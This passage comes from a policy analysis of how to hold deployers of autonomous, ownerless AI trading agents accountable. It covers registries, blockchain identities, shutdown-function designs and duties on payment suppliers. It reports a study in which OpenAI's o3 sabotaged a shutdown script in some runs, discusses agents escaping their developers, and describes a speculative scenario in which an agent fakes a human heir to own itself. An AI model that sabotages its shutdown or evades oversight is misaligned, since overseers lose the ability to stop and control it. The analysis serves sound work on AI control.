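- Standard registration creates a new "legal-governance object" with defined attributes and gives legal protection in return.
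- Full registration also requires a bond held in a smart contract, and an agreement on settling disputes that both people and software can read.

A deployer who abuses the arrangement risks losing its protection. Courts already take similar protection away from company owners in cases such as fraud, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

Limited liability would appeal most to deployers whom victims could have found and sued anyway. Without a stop function, the deployer in the worked example faces a 5 per cent chance each year of losing his $200,000, so this reward is worth up to $10,000 a year to him. It would be worth up to $500,000 a year to someone with $10 million. A deployer who expects to stay anonymous gains nothing from it, because he already expects to avoid paying damages.

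If the middle tier came with limited liability, it would protect the deployer's savings without requiring a bond, just as putting the agent in a company does. A legislature could avoid this drawback by reserving limited liability for the top tier.

Werbach expects the system to grow without a government mandate. Registration would give insurers the information they need to price risks, and cheaper insurance would bring in more registrants. *How to Count AIs* predicts that voluntary registration will fall short. Agents can lie about their identity, some customers prefer anonymity, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Strangers, including many of the trading agent's victims, have no chance to check.

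Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) want Delaware to create a legal entity for AI agents, and they warn that agent activity will otherwise move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. Nay runs an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. A Delaware entity might well keep respectable businesses in the United States, but it would give people who want to be anonymous no reason to identify themselves.

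### Agents with nobody behind them

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks that agents with no human owner are inevitable and that banning all of them would be a mistake. He argues that some will do useful, lawful work, and that if the law shuts them all out of the legitimate economy, they will be able to pay for computing only through crime. He compares a total ban to the war on drugs, which he thinks worsened the harm it was meant to reduce.

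Ball would instead give every agent a lasting identifier. If an agent has a human user, the identifier would usually lead back to that person. An agent without a human user would have its own entry and could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, the authorities would blacklist it and freeze its assets. Ball would also restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world, for example by preventing them from buying houses or operating bulldozers.

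This depends on agents responding to incentives. Ball expects them to, because an agent needs money to keep running whatever its goal. It also depends on identities being hard to replace, since a blacklisted agent could otherwise register again as a newcomer. A new identity must cost the agent more than it would lose by keeping the old one, so newcomers would need to pay a deposit or accept low trading limits until they had built up a record.

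Ball considers attaching the identifier to the model, so that serious crimes by some agents could lead to a ban on every ownerless agent running on the same model. An agent could not escape the ban by registering again. However, the rule would punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and outsiders often cannot tell which model an agent is using. Anyone can also modify an open-weight model and rename it.

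The case against banning the deployment of ownerless agents is weaker than the case against banning the agents themselves. A law could forbid people from launching such agents and still let existing ones register. Ball himself suspects that deliberate releases may one day count as crimes.

### What a blockchain identity proves

One register of agents already operates on a large scale. ERC-8004, a technical standard for identifying agents, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has since spread to other blockchains. Each entry is a token that points to a file listing the agent's name, a description, and the addresses and wallets it uses. Anyone can create an entry, and its owner can sell it or give it away.

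Ethereum's *ERC-8004* says the system can show that a file belongs to a particular entry but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. The required file has no field for a legally responsible person. An entry therefore proves only that whoever holds a certain key controls it, not who that is, whether the same person held the key last month, or whether there is any agent at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes current agent protocols in general for showing that an agent has technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

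*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) describes a registry that anyone could join without being checked. The first 10,000 entries appeared within 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Only 72 of the entries had description files that Liu's software could retrieve and read. In roughly the first two weeks, 1,816 of the entries changed hands at least once, so for those entries even a correct record of the first owner would soon have been out of date.

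*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 per cent of entries on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had both a valid file and at least one declared service. On Ethereum, the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the entries. Some of these wallets belonged to platforms that register agents for other people, so the registering wallet may not belong to the person who runs the agent.

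ERC-8004 also lets users rate agents, which might in principle compensate for the missing names. An agent's owner cannot rate it from the wallet that owns the entry, but can do so from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues calculated that fabricating or destroying a reputation costs a median of less than six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. They flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as apparently coordinated fakes. When they excluded those reviewers' ratings on Base, 87 per cent of the rated agents had no valid feedback left.

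*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) states that a registry entry is "only as meaningful as the cost of creating one". The survey distinguishes between using many wallets to register one agent each and using one wallet to register dozens of agents. A limit on entries per wallet would stop only the second, and a small fee would do little to deter either if a fake entry were worth more than the fee.

*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes identity tokens that nobody can transfer, so that an agent cannot keep its money and skills while passing its bad record to someone else. This would prevent the sale of identities, but an agent could still ignore its old token and start again unless counterparties distrusted agents with no history. The paper also cites the transponders that ships use to broadcast their identity. The comparison is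 apt, but it does not support the proposal, because tankers that carry sanctioned oil often switch their transponders off.

### Rules adopted or proposed by 2026

Governments have mostly regulated the companies that offer AI services, and few of their rules would identify the person behind an unstoppable agent.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in 2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of their actions and to work under documented, limited and revocable permission from the user. An agent whose deployer cannot withdraw its authority would be very unlikely to comply. The bill would probably not cover the trading agent in the worked example, because that agent serves no consumers.

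The European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues pointed out that this does not tell people which system it is. The Act will also require providers to enter many high-risk systems in an EU database. The high-risk list includes software for recruitment and credit scoring but not for trading. Each database entry describes a product, not each running copy.

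China relies on company filings and identity checks. Since 2022, providers of algorithms that could influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, and in 2023 the government extended this requirement to generative AI services. A 2019 regulation requires companies that offer blockchain information services to file as well and to verify their users' identities. The identity check comes closest to reaching an individual deployer, but it works only if the deployer uses a company that Chinese authorities can supervise.

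Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking that identity to an accountable person or department. The framework is voluntary and written for organisations that want to keep control of their agents.

### What other registers have achieved

A register can fail because people stay off it or because they give false information. Internet domain names show that these are separate problems. Nobody can use a .com address without registering it, so coverage is complete, but for years hardly anyone checked the owners' details. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 2.3 million domain names, about 5 per cent of those it studied, had obviously false contact information. A stricter study for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, found in 2010 that only 23 per cent of records were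 fully accurate.

Britain had a similar experience with company ownership. In 2016 it began requiring companies to name the people who ultimately control them, but the registrar did not verify the names. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. That year, a court convicted the businessman Kevin Brewer of filing false company information. He had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was, and then told the politicians. Identity checks for directors and owners became compulsory only in November 2025.

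A deployer could get around identity checks by paying someone else to register the agent under that person's real name. Criminals have long used such nominees to run companies.

An entry in a register usually costs little. American drone owners pay $5 for three years. When the United States created a register of company owners, the Treasury estimated that a simple business would spend about $85 on its first report, and that the total for more than 32 million companies would exceed $22 billion in the first year. The register opened in January 2024, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from it. Agents are easier to create than companies, so requiring an entry for every instance could cost far more than requiring one only for each deployer.

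Drones are also the closest comparison in that an unregistered drone flies as well as a registered one. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. The police never found anyone responsible. Britain made registration compulsory the following year, but people who intend to close an airport are unlikely to register.

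Investigators can sometimes identify an operator without a register. In September 2017 a drone struck a US Army helicopter near New York. Investigators used a serial number on a broken part to trace the pilot through the manufacturer's sales records. An agent leaves no physical parts to trace, but whoever sold it computing or exchanged its tokens may have similar records.

### How many counterparties must refuse

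Nobody has to approve a launch on an open network, so a compulsory register works only if unregistered agents lose enough business. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose an unregistered deployer never gets caught, while a registered one risks his $200,000. The table shows what share of its income an unregistered agent must lose to refusals before registering becomes the better choice.

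| What registration requires | Registered deployer's yearly result | Share of income an unregistered agent must lose |
|---|---|---|
| Only a verified name | $81,250 | About 7 per cent |
| A verified name and a monitored stop function | $39,250 | About 36 per cent |

These shares are only enough to get a deployer to register. An unregistered agent would run at a loss only if counterparties cut its income by more than 62.5 per cent. A register with more requirements needs more refusals, so a legislature might do better to begin with names alone and add duties as more counterparties join. But registering names alone would not make the agent any less dangerous.

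A 7 per cent loss looks achievable if large exchanges refuse unregistered agents, but a trading agent can often go elsewhere. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* contrasts regulated finance, where new counterparties must pass identity checks before trading, with blockchain finance, where contracts deal with any address that software controls. If the exchange is an immutable contract, nobody can add a check to it. A legislature can impose the duty on companies that run trading websites, stablecoin issuers and computing suppliers, but the agent may not need the websites.

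Counterparties must also know that they are dealing with an agent. A wallet looks the same whether a person or a program controls it. *How to Count AIs* would keep the current rules for people who trade for themselves, so an unregistered agent could avoid the check by posing as a human. Closing this gap would mean asking humans for proof of identity too, at least for large transactions.

### When the registrant dies or disappears

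A correct registry entry goes out of date when the deployer dies. In Hu and Fangting's speculative design, a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035 requires every agent to have a human owner and lets the owner name an heir. When the blockchain receives proof of the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership. The idea has a precedent in ERC-7878, a real proposed standard that lets token owners record a will and appoint executors.

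Hu and Fangting then consider how their own design could be abused. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over her agents. Someone who held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the profits. Worst of all, a contract that transfers a valuable agent when its owner dies gives the heir a reason to kill the owner. They respond by adding more witnesses, a waiting period and a chance for the supposedly dead owner to object. In the last scenario, the agent hires people to pass the identity checks, invents a human heir and uses the inheritance to become its own owner.

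A government register would avoid some of these problems because states already record deaths and courts already supervise estates. People could still abuse it by inventing an heir, a more elaborate version of using a company nominee.

How much a successor could do depends on the powers the deployer kept. If the deployer kept the monitored stop function and dies with nobody to take over, the yearly chance of the $10 million loss rises from 1 to 5 per cent, which adds about $33,000 to the expected loss for each month of delay. A duty to name a successor who has the necessary access and has agreed to act would therefore be valuable. If the deployer had given up all control, a successor could warn exchanges, answer a court's questions and hand over the daily surplus, but could not make the agent any safer.

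An heir may not want the job. The trading agent would bring her $41,250 a year after the cost of the stop function, along with the risk of a ruinous claim. Hu and Fangting leave open whether she could refuse. A legislature could let deployers name a professional firm to do it instead and pay it in advance, as some people do with the executors of their wills.

Expiry would be a useful addition. If an entry lapsed unless the registrant renewed it in person each year, counterparties could start to refuse the agent without anyone having to prove that the registrant had died. This would also work if the registrant had lost interest or gone into hiding.

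### Privacy and sealed identities

A public list of deployers would reveal much more than a list of company directors does. Blockchain transactions are visible to everyone, so a person's name next to a wallet address would expose the wallet's balance and entire transaction history. This can be dangerous. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. Chan and colleagues add that governments could misuse records of who runs which agent, and that companies could use an agent's activity to profile its user.

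*How to Count AIs* answers this with a comparison to credit cards. A shop checks that a card is valid, while the bank keeps the customer's identity on record and discloses it when the law requires. A register could likewise confirm that an agent has a verified deployer without revealing who it is. To guard against a dishonest official, the registrar could encrypt each name so that three of five independent bodies would have to cooperate to read it, which they would do only under a court order.

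Ball would go further and protect anonymous speech altogether. People could still have anonymous social media accounts, but nobody could rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. This distinction is sensible for most agents, though it would be hard to apply to one like Truth Terminal, which spoke in public and held a large amount of money.

European law points towards sealed records. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened registers of company owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. But if outsiders cannot see the names, the registrar has to do more of the checking. Global Witness could find the infant company owners only because Britain's register was public.

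### Registration in the four cases

In case (a), the victims already know who the deployer is. The register may help them prove that his agent made the trades, especially if he runs several.

The register is more useful in case (b), provided it records a successor. The law could also require a deployer living abroad to appoint a local representative, so that victims could at least deliver court papers. Neither measure would enable an insolvent deployer to pay.

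Registration is meant to prevent case (c). A deployer who gives his real name moves into case (a) or (b), but the people who most want to stay hidden have the strongest reason not to register. Some will register under a stolen name, which could lead victims to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

In case (d), nobody registers the agent before it escapes. It might use its developer's credentials, which would at least show investigators where it came from. A traceable identifier could have shortened the ten days it took to link the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI. An agent that tried to hide its origin would remove the identifier if it could. It could then use Ball's register to trade lawfully under its own name, but its victims would still have to find the developer by other means.

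## Requiring that every agent can be shut down

An agent keeps running after a registrar cancels its entry. A legislature could go further and require every agent to have a shutdown capability, a built-in way for named people to pause or end it. A deployer with few assets has little financial reason to pay for one, so a legal requirement might work where the threat of damages does not.

### What existing rules require

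The European Union already has a shutdown rule for some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, a regulation on sharing data, has applied since 12 September 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023). It covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to make data available. These contracts must contain functions that can stop or reset them, under the requirement for "safe termination and interruption" reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*.

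The duty applies to the vendor of an application that uses such contracts or, if there is no vendor, to anyone who deploys them for others as a business. A company that writes one only for internal use is exempt. According to the Act's preamble, interruption implies the consent of both parties to the data-sharing agreement, so Article 36 requires a stop function but doesn't give regulators the power to use it.

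The trading agent falls outside Article 36 because it trades tokens and does not share data. If it bought its price data through a contract that the article covers, someone might be able to stop that contract, but the agent could buy its data elsewhere.

Article 36 may not last, because the European Commission proposed deleting it in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, kept the deletion and repeated the Commission's reasons, which were that no harmonised standards existed, key terms such as "robustness" were unclear, and the stop mechanism was "potentially incompatible" with blockchains built on immutable ledgers. Frankfurt School (2026) also supports deletion and calls the provision impracticable. The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), by the Italian member Brando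 Benifei, would keep Article 36 so that the smart contracts it covers remain secure and controllable.

The complaint about missing standards is fair. The argument about immutable ledgers is weaker, because a blockchain can keep a permanent record of transactions and still run contracts that somebody can pause, as long as the developers include a stop function.

Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its own in February. Article 36 remains law until the two sides agree on a text.

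The EU's AI Act has a broader stop requirement. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The business using the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to amendments on 29 June, and the later deadlines took effect in July, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Trading is not a listed use, so Article 14 will not cover the agent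 in the worked example even after those dates.

Financial regulation comes closer. Since January 2018, the EU has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. But this rule applies to licensed firms trading financial instruments. A private person whose agent trades crypto tokens usually has no license, and the rule usually doesn't cover those tokens.

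California nearly adopted a shutdown duty for AI developers in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any versions derived from it, but only where the developer controlled them. Open-source developers had objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers, and the duty would not have covered copies that had been downloaded or had escaped. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use.

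| Rule | When somebody checks the stop function | What happens if it later fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act, Article 36 | The vendor assesses the contract and signs a declaration | The vendor is responsible, but the article sets no procedure for restoring the function |
| AI Act, Article 14 | For most listed uses, the provider assesses the system before sale and after any substantial modification | The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system |
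| EU algorithmic trading rules | The firm reviews its systems every year | The regulator can act against the firm |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer before training, then an outside auditor every year | The state could sue, but only over models the developer still controlled |

None of these remedies would stop an agent that its provider could no longer control. The provider could stop selling new copies but could not disable the copy causing harm.

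Measures since the veto have mostly been milder. California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to be able to shut their models down. A Montana bill from the same year originally required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to take back control from an AI system, but its final version required a risk management policy instead. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to assess the risk that people lose the ability to shut a model down. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act goes further than any of these, with revocable permissions for consumer agents.

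### How to build a stop function

Most designs control the agent's money rather than the AI model. The deployer puts the $30,000 into a smart contract that acts as a wallet. The agent can request payments with its private key, but the contract makes only those its code allows.

A **pause function** is the simplest design:

1. The contract stores a setting, either "running" or "paused", and a list of people who may change it.
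2. Each time the agent requests a payment, the contract checks the setting first.
3. If someone watching the agent sees a problem, a person on the list signs a message that changes the setting to "paused".
4. The contract refuses all payments until an authorised person restarts it.

The model can keep running until it uses up the computing it has already paid for. A sudden pause can also do damage, for example by leaving the agent unable to sell a token that is losing value. A better pause would let the agent close its existing positions but not open new ones, which is roughly what the AI Act means by a safe state.

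A **replaceable contract** has two parts. Users and the agent deal with a front contract at a fixed address, which holds the money and forwards every request to a second contract containing the rules. An administrator can point the front contract to a new set of rules. This allows repairs as well as a shutdown, but the new rules could also send all the money to the administrator. Many projects therefore delay each replacement by a few days, which gives users time to leave but is too slow in an emergency.

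A **spending cap** limits how much the agent can trade in a day or in one transaction. An **automatic circuit breaker** halts trading when some measure, such as losses in the past hour, crosses a limit. Both work even when no one is awake. If the $10 million loss built up evenly over ten hours, a breaker that stopped the agent after 30 minutes would limit the loss to $500,000. If the whole loss came from a single transaction, the breaker would react too late, but a cap might still help.

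Automatic shutdown is valuable because people are slow and make mistakes under pressure. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and one of the staff's attempted fixes made the problem worse. But an automatic rule detects only what its author thought to measure. A circuit breaker that monitored only the trading agent's own balance could miss losses that fell entirely on other people.

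**Shared keys** divide the power to stop the agent among several guardians, who might be friends of the deployer, professional firms or public bodies. The contract carries out a stop order only when enough of them sign it.

With **expiry by default**, the agent stops unless somebody renews it. The contract stores an end date, perhaps 30 days away, and rejects payments after that date. A renewal signed by the deployer or the guardians moves the date forward. The agent therefore stops if everyone with authority over it dies or loses interest, whereas an agent with only an ordinary pause function would keep running. If nobody was left to monitor the trading agent, a 30-day expiry would limit the increase in the expected loss to about $33,000. The drawbacks are that a forgotten renewal stops a useful agent, and that anyone who can withhold renewal can demand money for it.

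All of these designs have to be out of the agent's reach. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave several AI models a set of tasks and told them to allow themselves to be shut down while they worked. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. A stop function is therefore a poor safeguard if it is in a file that the agent can edit. It is better to put it in a contract that the agent cannot change, or in code fixed inside a secure enclave. But the contract controls only the money inside it, so an agent that can send its earnings to a new wallet can escape both the pause and the expiry date. To prevent this, the contract should pay only approved exchanges and suppliers.

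### How many guardians should have to agree

Suppose a trading agent has nine guardians. Each is reachable within an hour with probability 0.8 and corrupted with probability 0.1, and what happens to one guardian does not affect the others. "Corrupted" here means that someone else controls the guardian's key, through theft, bribery or threats. If *p* is the probability for one guardian, the probability that at least *k* of the nine are reachable, or corrupted, is

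**the sum, for i from k to 9, of C(9, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ**

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* guardians from nine. There are 126 ways to choose five, for example, so the chance that exactly five are corrupted is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0008. Adding the chances for six to nine gives 0.0009.

| Signatures needed | Chance of stopping the agent in time | Chance that corrupted guardians control it |
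|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | About 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.9997 | 0.05 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.98 | 0.0009 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.74 | 0.000003 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.13 | One in a billion |

Requiring five of nine guardians to sign is a good compromise on these figures. The figures slightly overstate the chance of stopping the agent in time, because a corrupted guardian might refuse to sign when the agent ought to stop. If only honest guardians count, each is available with probability 0.72, and the chance falls from 0.98 to 0.92.

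The right number also depends on what the guardians can do. If their keys can move money, a 0.61 chance of capture is too high. If one signature can only pause the agent for a day, the main cost of misuse is $400 in lost income, and the ability to stop the agent quickly may be worth that risk. A contract could let any one guardian order a one-day pause and require five to extend the pause or change the rules.

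The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. Guardians may live in the same time zone, work for the same company, use the same wallet software or obey the same government. If there is a 5 per cent chance that something makes all nine unreachable at once, such as a failure of the messaging service that alerts them, the chance of stopping the agent in time drops to 0.93. A 1 per cent chance that a single flaw exposes all nine keys has a much larger effect, raising the chance of capture about twelvefold, from 0.0009 to about 0.011.

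This happened to the Ronin network, which served the game Axie Infinity and required five of nine keys to approve withdrawals. In March 2022, hackers stole about $620 million after breaking into Sky Mavis, the game's developer. Sky Mavis held four of the keys, and the hackers used a permission that nobody had cancelled to obtain a fifth signature from another organisation.

Guardians can also all make the same mistake. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, where several people had to approve each transfer from the affected wallet. The approvers all relied on a web page that the thieves had altered, so they approved replacing the wallet's contract, thinking it was a routine payment. At Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, the keys were supposedly spread over many computers. After Chinese police detained its chief executive in 2023,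 the team disclosed that all the computers ran under his personal cloud account.

A law that only required a certain number of guardians would not have addressed these weaknesses. It would also need to require that the guardians have different employers, be based in different countries and use different software, and that they hold a practice shutdown from time to time to show which of them respond.

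### Evidence that these controls work, and that people abuse them

Allen and colleagues consider it an open research question which safeguards against unstoppable agents will work. Almost all the practical evidence comes from smart contracts.

A fast pause can save a lot of money. In February 2021, an attacker began draining a $35 million pool at Yearn, an automated investment service. Yearn's team stopped the attack within 11 minutes, and the pool lost about $11 million. The team saved at most the other $24 million, since the attacker might not have managed to take all of it.

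Compound, a lending service, had no such function when a faulty update in September 2021 began giving away tokens worth about $80 million. Any change to the contracts required a voting and waiting process that took about a week, and people kept collecting the tokens in the meantime.

The exchange Balancer allows a rare comparison, within one project, between programs that could be paused and programs that could not. Its designers let the team pause each trading pool only for a limited time after launch, so that users would not have to trust the team indefinitely. When an attacker exploited a calculation error in November 2025, the team could pause newer pools but not many of the older ones. Estimates at the time put the thefts at more than $100 million. Balancer's design was the reverse of expiry by default, because the human control expired while the program kept running.

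If operators retain power over an agent, a court can also order them to use it. In February 2023, the High Court in England ordered the operators of Oasis, a service for managing crypto loans, to help recover tokens stolen a year earlier from Wormhole, another service. The operators used their power to replace a contract and took more than $200 million in tokens out of the thief's control. Oasis said it had not known that its administrators' keys made this possible. The administrators might have been able to use the same power over other customers' deposits.

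Administrator keys have also enabled many thefts. In March 2021, a thief used the administrator's key to PAID Network to replace its token contract and create about 59 million tokens for himself. The analytics company Chainalysis attributed 43.8 per cent of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2024 to compromised private keys, though that includes the keys to ordinary wallets. Badly protected stop functions are dangerous even when nobody steals anything. In November 2017, a user, apparently by accident, took control of a contract on which hundreds of Parity wallets depended and triggered its self-destruct function. More than $150 million in ether has been stuck ever since.

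The keys in the Ronin, Bybit and PAID thefts could move money or replace code. A key that can only pause an agent is much less useful to a thief, although he could still use it for extortion, or to profit from a default by stopping the agent from repaying a loan. The Parity accident shows why a stop should be reversible. This evidence supports requiring only a temporary pause much better than it supports requiring that somebody keep general control.

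### The censorship objection

Someone who can stop an agent for causing harm can also stop it for criticising a government. Officials could compel the guardians to act, and criminals could threaten them. Many people build on blockchains to prevent this. Allen and colleagues describe resistance to censorship as a blockchain's most distinctive form of availability, and trace part of crypto culture to a wish not to rely on trusted intermediaries. The Tornado Cash user who donated to Ukraine had a good reason to want a service that nobody could switch off.

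Supporters of a mandate can reply that the power could be narrow. A pause could end automatically after a week unless a court extended it. Guardians could live in several countries, and the contract could publish every use of the power. Lawmakers could also limit the mandate to agents that control significant amounts of money and exempt those that only publish or store information. As Allen and colleagues note, many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only". Where the founders already have a hidden power to intervene, a mandate could replace it with a public and limited one.

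These limits reduce the danger but do not remove it. A contract that counts signatures works the same way whether five guardians signed to prevent a fraud or because their governments threatened them. The objection is persuasive for an agent that publishes news in a dictatorship, where a wrongful stop could do more harm than the agent. It is much less persuasive for an agent that can lose $10 million of other people's money and whose owner would lose $400 a day during a mistaken pause.

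A US federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A ban on publishing agent software without a stop function would therefore be harder to defend in the United States than a rule about running such software with real money.

### Why the duty works best before launch

Before launch, the deployer can add a stop function or decide not to proceed. If he launches an immutable contract without a stop function, a regulator who finds out a month later can punish him, but nobody can comply with an order to add one.

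A stop function that existed at launch can also disappear. Guardians may lose their keys or die. The agent may copy itself to a machine where the function does not exist. The deployer may remove the function, perhaps to avoid liability, and a widely used template for smart contracts lets an owner give up control permanently with a single transaction. A law could prohibit that transaction and require deployers to replace missing guardians within a set time, but both rules depend on the deployer still being present and willing to obey.

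Expiry by default is the best answer to this problem, because the agent then keeps running only if somebody keeps complying. A regulator could require guardians to carry out a successful practice shutdown before each renewal. If they neglected to do so, the agent would stop without a court order. However, the expiry date too has to be designed in from the start.

A mandate has the least effect on people who intend to break it. In the worked example, a deployer who can expect to lose his entire $200,000 in a lawsuit is still $40,000 a year better off without the monitored stop function. A fine of everything he owns would outweigh that saving only if he faced at least about a 20 per cent chance of being caught each year. If the chance were 10 per cent, the fine would have to be $400,000, twice what he has.

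Careless deployers are easier to influence because many will use standard software. If its developer includes a spending cap and a 30-day expiry by default, most of these deployers will probably leave both in place. A legislature could require companies that sell agent software to include such defaults. Anyone determined to build an unstoppable agent could delete the safeguards from an open-source version, but that deliberate act would make fault easier to prove.

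The precautions in the mandate should also depend on how much damage an agent can do. For an agent that could lose at most $100,000, a monitored stop function reduces risk by only $4,000 a year, far less than the function costs. Caps and expiry dates cost very little once someone has written the code, so they could apply to all agents, while paid monitoring could apply only to those that can do serious damage.

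### Shutdown duties in the four cases

In case (a), a court can order the deployer to use the stop function, and can jail him for contempt if he refuses. If the guardians hold the keys, the court can order them to stop the agent as well. Stopping the agent early may prevent most of the loss.

The choice of design matters most in case (b). If only the deployer can use the pause function, no one can use it after he dies, and a court may be unable to make him use it if he lives abroad. Guardians in several countries could still act, and an expiry date would work even if they did not. Monitoring is less reliable because an insolvent deployer will stop paying for it, though he could be required to pay a year in advance.

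In case (c), the person most determined to stay anonymous is also likely to ignore the mandate. But an anonymous deployer who used standard software with an expiry date would have to keep renewing the agent, and investigators might be able to trace a renewal. Guardians could also pause the agent without knowing who deployed it.

Rules that take effect at launch or sale don't cover case (d), because the escaped agent was never launched or sold. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. SB 1047's duty would have started before training, which is early enough, but it would not have covered agents outside the developer's control. A better rule for laboratories would require everything an agent needs during a test to expire, including its passwords, spending limit and access to computers. An escaped agent would then lose its developer's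 resources within hours, though it could survive if it had already found replacements.

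## Duties on those who supply computing, payments and access

An agent that has lost access to its developer's computers and passwords must find others, and an agent launched on purpose needs its own from the start. Many of the suppliers are identifiable companies with offices and money, so a legislature could put duties on them even when nobody can find the deployer.

### The argument that accountability evaporates

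Hu and Rong doubt that such duties would work. *Sovereign Agents* argues that accountability "systematically evaporates" because the operator of each technical layer an agent depends on has a good reason not to answer for the layer above. A cable company carries data without regard to its content, much as a highway authority does not answer for where drivers go. An internet provider forwards packets it cannot read. Validators process transactions without judging their purpose. Neither the owner of a rented machine nor the maker of its processor can see inside the enclave where the agent runs. Nobody can sue the agent itself, which is the top layer.

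This argument overlooks that a supplier unable to see what an agent is doing may still be able to act against it, once told which wallet, machine or account to target. Hu and Rong partly concede this later in the paper, where they write that an agent's need to buy computing gives outsiders economic leverage, and that several parties acting together may achieve what none could alone.

The effect of a supplier's refusal also depends on whether the agent can switch to another supplier. Only Circle can freeze Circle's stablecoin, so it can block an agent from using the coin without anyone else's help, but a machine owner who refuses to run an agent achieves little if another owner will run it.

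### Stablecoin issuers

A stablecoin is a smart contract that keeps a list of addresses and balances. The issuer holds keys that can add an address to a blacklist, and the contract checks the blacklist before every transfer. If the sender is on it, the transfer fails, so the tokens stay in the wallet and whoever holds the private key can no longer move them. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) describes a typical case from 9 November, when Tether blacklisted five addresses in a single Ethereum block.

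The largest test came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking unit. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reports that the total frozen by Tether later reached nearly $1.57 billion.

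The thieves kept most of the assets that had no issuer to freeze them. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen total at $2.85 billion on 22 November, with another $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the attack. Thieves usually move stolen funds into ether and bitcoin, because no company can blacklist an address that holds them. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that about $175 million of the stolen assets had been converted into bitcoin by 7 November. After the Bybit theft of 2025, the hackers converted 86.29 per cent of the stolen ether into bitcoin within a month, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Once a thief has swapped stablecoins for another asset, the stablecoins belong to the buyer, so a late freeze harms the buyer instead of the thief.

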